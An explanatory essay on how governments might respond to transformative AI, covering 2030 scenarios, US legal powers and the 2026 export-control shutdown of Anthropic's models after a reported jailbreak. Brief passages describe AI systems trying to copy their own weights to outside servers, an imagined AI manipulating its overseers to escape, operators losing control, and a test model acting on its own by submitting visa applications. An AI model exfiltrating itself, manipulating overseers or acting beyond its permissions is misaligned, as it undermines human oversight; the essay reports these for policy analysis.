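# How Public Institutions Should Respond to Transformative Artificial Intelligence

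## Which futures governments are asked to prepare for

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a change comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Governments, regulators, courts, tax authorities and international bodies have to take the possibility seriously well before it arrives, because nearly every response takes years, whether it is hiring specialists, passing laws, negotiating treaties or rebuilding a tax base. In *Radical Optionality*, the legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026) assume a real possibility of such AI within ten years, though they concede that people have long argued over whether and when it will come.

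Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so software that did ordinary office work cheaply and in enormous quantity might qualify without outthinking anyone. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic description in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and thought the first such machine more likely than not to appear before 2000. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

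The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term "technological singularity" for the outcome of that explosion. It refers to a hypothetical point after which machine-driven progress is too fast for humans to predict or steer. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) notes that John von Neumann had already spoken of a "singularity" in human history, though von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the idea, and said he would be surprised if such intellect appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

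Both men relied on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Whether this leads to runaway progress depends on how long each generation takes. Suppose the first new generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. An endless series of generations then fits into two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If each generation takes as long as the last, perhaps because experiments have to wait for chips or data, progress is steady. Much of the disagreement over the future of AI is about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

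As of December 2026, AI does a good part of this work. The strongest models operate as agents that take a goal, make a plan, use software tools and check the results. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a planning document from the UK Government Office for Science, includes figures from the research group METR on the length of software tasks that leading models can complete about half the time. That length rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours in February 2026. By the end of the year, models often finished jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading laboratories, and in mathematics they have gone from olympiad gold medals in 2025 to proofs of famous open problems. But their abilities are uneven, and developers' methods for keeping them within their instructions are imperfect.

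### Three futures

Two official exercises from 2026 describe how AI might develop by 2030. In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) outlined four paths, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They found too little evidence to rule out any of them, and the experts they consulted had low confidence in their forecasts. The UK Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios based on three trajectories. Neither document includes probabilities. For policy, the paths can be grouped into three: a jump within months, a change over years or decades, and a plateau.

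People fear four main harms. Misuse means someone uses a capable model for cyberattacks, weapons or fraud. Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Power may concentrate in a few companies or one government. Workers may lose their wages because machines do the same job for less.

In a jump, AI research speeds itself up so sharply that decades of expected progress arrive within one budget cycle. Officials would see little of it directly. In the British "Take-Off" scenario, which begins in 2029, the public uses systems about six months behind the frontier (the most capable models of the moment), and even close allies get access months after the American government does. The warning signs are fragmentary. A leaked memo suggests that the leading system tried to copy its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to an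 outside server; other incidents look isolated, and the fixes appear to work. Vinge thought the event might surprise even the researchers who set it off. Statistics would be late to show the very strange combination of unemployment above recession levels and growth like that of the post-war boom.

The main fears are loss of control over AI and concentrated power. Vinge explained the first by asking readers to imagine themselves in an AI's position, locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" for the masters that also happened to open the door. In the British scenario of concentrated power, an American public-private partnership commands millions of AI workers, China has nationalised its whole AI sector, and middle powers have very little say.

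The ordinary instruments of government are better suited to a change over years or decades, because it would show up in vacancies, wages and tax receipts while there was still time to respond. How those figures would change is much less certain. Two of the British scenarios give AI the same capability score but lead to different economic outcomes. In "Augmented Growth", people stay involved in most tasks, unemployment holds steady, and wages in the occupations most exposed to AI rise with productivity. In "Transformation Economy", firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, only half of the displaced workers find new employment, entry-level hiring collapses in many sectors, and income tax revenue falls as welfare spending rises. The outcomes differ because of law, custom, market concentration and the supply of compute (the computing power used to train or run AI). Governments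 can influence all four, which is a good reason not to predict the social outcome from the technology alone.

They can also be slow to use what they have. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Justin Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department that adopted a model to detect fraud. The model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. But the department had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings, so it followed up late and inconsistently. Delays like this, across thousands of organisations, are the main reason to expect that even very capable AI might take decades to change an economy.

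A plateau in AI progress would probably show up first in the financial news. In the British "Slow Burn" scenario, progress slows after 2028, share prices fall, many start-ups collapse, and growth weakens for a while without a recession. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes more technical signs. Large automation projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide the failure, and then demand for faster hardware disappears because nobody can use the extra speed. A market crash on its own would prove little. In another British scenario, "Open Frontier", developers' valuations drop because cheap models with freely downloadable weights have nearly caught up with the expensive ones. That scenario is also quite dangerous even though AI capability has levelled off, because criminals and states automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and operators occasionally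 lose control of their systems.

Forecasts of a plateau have so far underestimated AI progress. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, includes one in which a shortage of data holds models back by 2026. This did not happen. Hobbs and colleagues, working from information up to October 2025, describe a slow path on which AI can handle well-scoped tasks of hours or days by 2030. Models can already do this in software. Even if progress stopped tomorrow, governments would therefore be dealing with AI close to what the slow path describes for 2030.

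### When the specialists disagree

Officials who read these documents face an old problem, which Rubin (2020) posed as a general question in *Beneficial Precaution*: what should policy makers do when some technical specialists predict a catastrophe, others dismiss it, and nobody outside the field can follow the argument? Edward Rubin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, was writing about the singularity, by which he meant the point at which machines design, build and operate other machines. Governments need do nothing if the sceptics are right, but if the sceptics are wrong and governments have not prepared, he expected mass unemployment and inequality severe enough to destroy democracy.

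Rubin drew on the example of climate change, over which, by his account, specialists disagreed for about three decades. Governments could have spent those decades on renewable energy, mass transit and intelligent buildings, which would have softened the crisis and were worth having anyway. He proposed measures for the singularity that would also soften a crisis and be worth having without one: retraining unemployed workers for service jobs, more money for the arts, and schooling that prepares people for leisure as well as work.

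This rule is sensible, but it helps most with lost wages in a slow transition. Retraining workers does nothing about a stolen model or a system that resists correction. If AI capabilities jumped within months, modest benefits would not have decades to accumulate. The rule also gives no guidance on the measures people fight over, which are those that would be costly if the sceptics turned out to be right, such as a halt to AI training.

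Allenby (2021), in *Governance In The Time Of The Technological Singularity*, suggested handling the disagreement another way, by treating the singularity as a scenario ("if this were to happen, then…") rather than trying to predict it. Officials then don't have to pick the right expert, but recognizing the scenario as it begins is harder. Allenby's early signs included accelerating information technology, failing institutions and a public retreat into simple narratives, and he judged all of them present in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A finance ministry cannot use signs that broad to determine which of the three futures it is in.

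### What a state can be

A government can respond to any of these futures in at least seven roles, and how useful each role is depends a good deal on how fast events move.

| Role of the state | Jump within months | Change over years or decades | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner: holds shares or runs the laboratory | Could command the leading systems, if it acted in time | Could collect part of the profits for the public | May be left with shares that have lost value |
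| Customer: buys AI and attaches conditions | Contracts may bring early access | Conditions can spread good practice through public services | Can choose among cheaper suppliers |
| Licensor: approves training or release | Useful only if the law already exists | Can tighten or relax terms as evidence arrives | Rules may outlive their purpose |
| Inspector: tests models and examines developers | Best hope of early warning | Follows dangerous abilities from model to model | Still has misuse to watch for |
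| Emergency manager: handles attacks and runaway systems | The central role, with very little time | Handles occasional incidents | Deals mostly with cyberattacks |
| Tax collector: raises revenue from the new income | Receipts lag far behind events | May have to replace falling taxes on wages | Faces a market slump, then business as usual |
| Treaty partner: agrees limits and checks with other states | Needs agreements already in force | Has time to negotiate and verify | Faces less pressure to agree |

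These roles overlap. In ScienceAlert, the Maastricht economist Wim Naudé proposed that governments calm a race for superintelligence by promising to buy a system that falls just short of it. The runner-up would then still earn money, and competitors would have less reason to cut corners on safety. He also suggested that the winner's tax rate should depend on how friendly its system was, and observed that a high enough rate would amount to nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership of a company or its assets.

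State involvement can also be ranked by how deeply it reaches into a company. The lightest form is gathering information, for instance by requiring developers to report what their models can do. Next is inspection, in which officials test the models and examine the records themselves. Under approval, a company may not train or release a model until a public body agrees. Under direction, the state decides what the company builds, or for whom. The deepest form is ownership. A government can get most of the way to ownership through contracts, orders and rules without buying shares, a process known as soft nationalisation. In both of the middle British scenarios, the US government has done so by 2030.

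Ownership is an awkward top rung, though, because a state's control over a company need not match its stake. In August 2025 the American government agreed to buy 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion. Under the terms Intel announced, the stake is passive, with no board seat, governance rights or right to information. On paper, that gives the government less access to information about the company than an inspector would have. The steelmaker US Steel is the opposite case. The Spokesman-Review reported in June 2025 that the government would hold one share, and that the company's charter would list nearly a dozen actions requiring approval from the president or a delegate. CBS News reported that these include changing the company's name.

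The distinction matters for the public stakes in AI companies that politicians and executives began to discuss in mid-2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to partial public ownership. A month later Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, relayed a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested 5 per cent. Income from such shares might help with lost wages, but the shares would not let anyone stop a training run unless they came with rights like those in the US Steel charter.

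### Five positions

The main proposals differ over how far along this scale a government should go, and when. Supporters of state ownership or direction, the best known of whom is former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, want or expect the government to take charge of building the most capable systems. Advocates of oversight would leave development in private hands but have public bodies inspect, test and, where necessary, restrain the developers. Others would use laws or treaties to limit how fast AI capabilities grow, or to stop development altogether. Adam Thierer and other defenders of markets would rely on existing law, voluntary standards and society's ability to adapt. Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on public expertise and legal authority now, but delay heavy regulation until it is clearly needed.

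## What the law already lets governments do, and what happened in 2026

The American government started controlling frontier models before anyone had settled the argument between these five positions. It already had at least six legal powers that reach AI developers to some degree. Congress created most of them to deal with other things, such as missile parts, steel, patents and foreign bank accounts. In 2026 officials stretched one of those powers to take two of the world's most capable models offline. On other occasions they got what they wanted from developers without using any legal power.

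### Powers written for other purposes

Export controls reach furthest. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technical information abroad. Its "deemed export" rule also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company without public rule-making, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

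Export controls apply only when something is exported. Model weights meet that requirement well enough, since whoever copies them has the model, but a customer who types a question into a chatbot never receives the weights. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members didn't think existing law covered it.

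The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate scarce materials and facilities, pay firms to expand production, and require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other work. Officials can also use the Act to demand information about an industry. President Biden used that power in an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ computing operations, along with the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Pentagon could probably use the Act to get priority access to a developer's compute. Making a company build a new kind of model would be harder, because the Commerce Department's own regulations let a firm refuse an order for something it does not supply. Because the Act is about production, it offers very little help to an official who wants to keep a model off the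 market.

A supply-chain-risk designation works through the government's own purchasing. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems, and tell contractors to keep its products out of them, if an adversary might use those products to sabotage or subvert the systems. The secretary must make the finding in writing, conclude that no milder measure would be enough, and notify Congress. A designated company can lose a good deal of business, but it is still free to sell to everyone else.

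The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, once he has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that the Treasury has used its sanctions powers to stop companies providing some cloud services to Russia, which is quite similar to cutting off a chatbot. But the Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, and text produced by a model may well qualify.

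The government can also order secrecy. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, when a defence agency considers a patent application dangerous to national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. The inventor can claim compensation. AI developers can avoid this by not applying for patents, and they tend to keep weights and training methods as trade secrets anyway. Ordinary classification doesn't cover this information either, unless the government owns, controls or commissioned it. The main exception is information about nuclear weapon design, which the Atomic Energy Act makes secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even in a private laboratory. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the Act a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research, but Congress has passed no equivalent for AI.

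Finally, the Fifth Amendment lets the government take property outright for public use if it pays just compensation, which courts usually equate with market value. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, so the government would probably have to pay for a developer's weights as well as its buildings and chips. The price would be very high. *Government control of AI has begun*, a spring 2026 newsletter from Transformer, reports that a new funding round would value Anthropic alone at more than $900 billion. Delaying a product by regulation usually requires no compensation, which gives officials a strong reason to prefer control over ownership.

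### The steel seizure of 1952

The Fifth Amendment sets the terms of a taking but does not specify who may order one. The Supreme Court addressed that question during the Korean War. In April 1952 steelworkers were about to strike, and President Harry Truman feared that a stoppage would leave soldiers short of ammunition. On 8 April he ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents were to keep running them on the government's behalf.

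The companies sued at once. On 2 June, less than eight weeks after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no power to seize the mills. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that a president's authority must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither authorised the seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes.

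Lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson thought presidential power was strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress. An order to seize an AI laboratory would have weak legal support under that test. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The nearest surviving authority is a clause in the 1948 conscription law that allows the president to take over a plant whose owner refuses a defence order. A president who wanted to seize a laboratory only because it seemed too dangerous to leave in private hands would need a new law.

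### Licensing models and classifying research

A new law would have to comply with the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. The closest precedent involves Snuffle, encryption software that Daniel Bernstein wrote as an academic project. He wanted to publish a paper along with the source code, the version that programmers can read. The State Department treated encryption as a munition, so he needed a licence. In 1996 a federal district court accepted that source code is speech, so Bernstein could challenge the licence requirement as a prior restraint, an official ban on speech before it takes place. The appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the compiled version that only a machine can use. The government stopped contesting the case before the Supreme Court could rule, and the question is still open.

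Weights look much more like object code than like an essay. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and probably protects what people write with a model's help. They still expect courts to uphold a licensing law for models, because courts allow licensing of speech when it comes with procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide within a short fixed time and a court to review the decision promptly. An AI licensing law would be much more vulnerable to challenge if it set no deadline for the agency's decisions and allowed no appeal.

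Classifying research is harder to defend. Scientific papers are clearly speech, so the government would have to show that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after others published similar information. The government would have an even weaker case against a paper on a better training method, because any harm would depend on someone with a vast amount of compute using the method, and then on what the resulting model did.

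Alex Mark and Aaron Scher's doubts about classification deserve some weight, because they work at organisations that worry about catastrophic AI and they think both measures are sound policy. They also point out that, under the American courts' major questions doctrine, Congress must clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance, so an agency can't build a licensing system out of an old statute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a letter to do something quite close to that.

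### From a contract dispute to a voluntary review

The year's first clash was over a contract in which Anthropic wanted to limit how the Pentagon could use its Claude models. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announcing that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with his department. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior official for research and engineering, called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with "a god-complex". Congress created the power to make such designations to deal with sabotage by an adversary, but Anthropic had asked for terms in a contract. Rozenshtein thought the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in mid-June. OpenAI, xAI and later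 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose.

By the spring, Transformer reported, the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies adopt Anthropic's most powerful model, Mythos, despite the designation. It had also asked Anthropic not to give any more customers access to Mythos. Officials seem to have worried that the wrong people would get access to the model's hacking ability, and that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve both new customers and the government.

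This request had no legal basis, so Anthropic could in theory have ignored it, but doing so would have made a bad relationship worse. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The description is fair, because a company was holding back a product at officials' request and nobody had written down what would make the next product acceptable.

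In May, Trump nearly signed a more formal measure, an order on AI. Axios reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, spoke to him shortly before he postponed signing it. Trump told reporters that he did not want to hinder the American lead over China. The version he signed on 2 June was milder. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that officials had cut the period for reviewing a model before release from 90 days to 30.

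The order set up a voluntary system in which developers may give the government early access to a model, and the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, runs classified tests of the model's abilities. The order legally binds only federal agencies, which the president can direct without asking Congress. The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that Trump expressly disclaimed in the order any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements. Another firm, Skadden, was already advising developers to treat the review as a practical constraint. Its *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that they consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

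In a memorandum of 6 June on national security, the president again relied on his authority over his own departments. According to Axios, national-security agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers, and three months to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. By October they also had to create a partnership with frontier developers to share intelligence on threats and test models together. Neither document gave anyone the power to stop a model's release.

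### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes it as a limited version of Mythos 5, a more advanced model that the company had kept from most customers because of cybersecurity fears. Security researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Rasser, the government issued its order about 24 hours after the researchers' discovery.

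At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It immediately needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal charges (PYMNTS, *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

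Lutnick gave no explanation in the letter. The government's case came from Sacks, who had left his White House post. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyberweapon work. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort when Anthropic refused. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

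Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said the flaws demonstrated to it were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers had helped the company attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities, though Anthropic expected somebody to find one eventually. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no developer could release anything. It also said that the government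 should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Outsiders could not tell which account was right, because nobody published the jailbreak and Rasser found it unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's findings. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order did little for security, since an attacker could switch to OpenAI's model and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. If Sacks was right, officials had good reason to hurry, but that wouldn't explain why Lutnick could not tell the company in writing what was wrong. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, which weakened the government's claim that this was purely a technical matter.

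The legal basis was just as uncertain. Lutnick cited a rule on exports for use by foreign military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but his order applied to foreigners of every nationality. He also cited a provision for "interim controls" on emerging technology. Neither settles whether using a model amounts to receiving an export, and the Harvard Law Review essay gives several reasons to doubt that it does. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and its definition of a deemed export leaves out object code.

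The government's best counterargument probably rests on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay's response is that people can also reverse-engineer object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the rules do not treat object code as a deemed export.

Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might itself be an export. This theory works well for dangerous answers, but it does not obviously justify cutting off a foreigner who wants help with a spreadsheet, unless Anthropic's filters were too poor to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones,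 which was the fact in dispute.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed the first lawsuit on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary court review of federal agencies, so challengers have to show that officials went beyond the statute altogether or violated the Constitution.

Negotiation proved faster than litigation. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations, writing that appropriate safeguards were now in place. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and agencies. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and that nobody had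 explained how Anthropic had resolved the original concerns. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and Fable 5 began to return the next day.

DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI began a limited release on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, and said that government reviews of this kind were not sustainable. Within one month, the government had issued Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties and made only a request of OpenAI, yet both companies ended up releasing a model to a limited group of customers.

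### A secret framework, an accord and a task force

The 2 June order gave agencies until 1 August to turn voluntary review into a formal process. They met the deadline, a White House official told Semafor, and on 4 August officials briefed a handful of companies and told them that the government would not publish the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) explains that firms that were not briefed might not volunteer for a review whose terms they had never seen. It is reasonable to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them. It is harder to justify hiding the procedure, such as how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and what a company can do if it disagrees.

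On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House under which the companies would strengthen their internal controls, submit to audits and have their boards oversee safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that all the commitments are voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

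Trump also ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". In official American documents since then, the new term can refer to ordinary software and doesn't imply a system that exceeds the best humans.

The new name carried over to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force whose four leaders Trump named at the start of October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that it has no statutory authority. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. They did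 not discuss any new laws or rules.

After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate inadequate fixes or late notification of incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that a vice-chair, Emil Michael, will build the system through which laboratories give early warning of breaches and jailbreaks. The system depends on companies telling the government things they would prefer to keep quiet, and a company deciding how much to tell Michael will remember that he called Amodei a liar during the contract dispute. In early December the force was still at work, and outsiders were still sending it suggestions. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) argues that it should prepare for other safeguards to fail.

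The June directive is partly reassuring for anyone worried about a jump in capabilities within months, because officials went from a private tip to a worldwide shutdown in about a day. But they have never published the level of danger at which they would do it again. Truman seized the steel mills through a public order that his lawyers had to defend in open court, whereas Lutnick acted through a confidential letter that gave no reasons. Anthropic could bargain with the department that had shut down its models, or sue it under a statute that sharply limits court review, but it had no independent body to appeal to.

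## The case for government ownership or direction

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the American government would be slow to take AI seriously and then intervene abruptly. The Fable shutdown of June 2026 looks much like that. Aschenbrenner and others who favour state direction think a government that will take charge anyway should prepare to do so rather than improvise in a crisis. Some on the left reach a similar conclusion from democratic principle and are much less concerned about China.

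### The national-security argument

Aschenbrenner made his case in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He called it insane to let a start-up develop superintelligence, and asked readers to imagine Uber improvising the atomic bomb. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Superintelligence could arrive by about 2030, and a lead of a few months could decide a war.
2. China and other states will do all they can to steal it, and a private company probably can't keep its weights safe from them.
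3. Whoever commands it will hold power comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and only democratic governments have a chain of command that has proved itself with such weapons.
4. Competing companies will not slow down at the dangerous moment, and ordinary regulation works too slowly to make them.
5. The government must therefore direct the building of superintelligence, and should start a couple of years ahead.

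Aschenbrenner presented this mainly as a forecast. He pointed to early 2020, when American officials went from near-indifference about covid to spending more than a tenth of national income within weeks. He expected a similar shift on AI around 2026 or 2027, and a government project by 2028 at the latest. So far, officials have become alarmed and acted suddenly, but the leading developers are still separate companies that choose their own training runs.

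In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that this was the first of 32 recommendations. The comparison is somewhat misleading, because the Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb under army command, while the Commission wanted multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their supplies. That is much closer to how the Pentagon buys aircraft. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, noted that neither Congress nor the Trump administration intended to regulate AI much. A proposal to build faster than China fit that position better than a proposal to restrain American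 firms. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the evidence behind the recommendation threadbare.

Harris and Harris (2025) tried to supply some evidence in *America's Superintelligence Project*. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, and they spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special-forces operators, intelligence officers and laboratory researchers. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, so China might learn of a breakthrough before Washington did. On this view, the United States has no lead to protect until it secures the laboratories. They would delay China's progress and secure American research before pushing towards superintelligence.

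Readers cannot check the claim about penetration, because it rests largely on anonymous interviews and long passages are blacked out. The findings on data centres are more specific. A former operator who toured one site judged that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility, and the site's head of security estimated that repairs would take six months or more. Another finding is that one Taiwanese firm, ASPEED, makes about 70 per cent of the small chips that supervise servers even when the main machine is off. Anyone who tampered with those chips could reach many data centres at once.

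All this is a good argument for protecting the laboratories but a weaker one for running them. Harris and Harris themselves recommend most of their security measures whether or not a national project goes ahead. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that armies depend completely on electricity, steel and computing, yet governments mostly remained customers for them. The analogy has limits, because a spy can copy an AI model but not a power station. Even so, a government could impose strict security on several private companies and help them meet it. To justify a state-directed project, its supporters also need the premises about command and about slowing down at the right moment.

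Another criticism, made in *Against Aschenbrenner*, is that Aschenbrenner's account contributes to a dangerous race more than it describes one, because officials who believe that superintelligence will decide the next war will act accordingly, and so will their rivals. This doesn't show that any of his premises is false, but it does mean that a government which adopts his plan can't treat China's behaviour as fixed.

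### The democratic argument

*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), a column published on 30 October by the journalist Spencer Ackerman, argues that a weapon of mass destruction should not belong to a few very rich men while other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. Ackerman cited Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He complained that outsiders can't see into the laboratories and so can't tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or inflating their share prices. He thought the public should take the industry from its owners in either case.

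Ackerman also attacked a bill that Anthropic had drafted. It would let regulators block a model only if the model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He read this as permission to harm up to 50. That is unfair, because the threshold limits only when regulators can block a release, and victims of smaller harms could still sue. But he was right that a company was helping to write the limits on its own power, and voters who dislike those limits have no say in Anthropic's decisions.

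Many readers took Ackerman's column for a call to bail out the industry. Three days later he republished it as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), explaining that he wanted the owners to get nothing and proposing to use the Defense Production Act to confiscate their property. But the Act no longer authorizes seizures, and the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes.

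Ackerman's case is stronger than Aschenbrenner's in one respect, because it doesn't depend on imminent superintelligence or a race with China. Even AI that only replaced office workers would give its owners a great deal of power over other people. The difficulty is who the new owner would be. Ackerman dislikes how AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, yet a seizure under a defence statute would hand their models to security officials. His argument supports an owner that voters can hold to account, which means deciding who can appoint and dismiss the managers. Adam Thierer rejects the whole approach. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he observes that every big advance in communications has brought similar calls for the state to manage or own it.

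### The forms control could take

Proposals for government ownership or direction of AI differ over who would own the developers, who would choose what to train, and what a government would need before it could begin. Few advocates want the state simply to buy the laboratories and employ their researchers as civil servants.

| Form | Who owns the developers | Who decides what to train | What the state needs first |
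|---|---|---|---|
| Full takeover | The state | Public officials | A new law and money for compensation |
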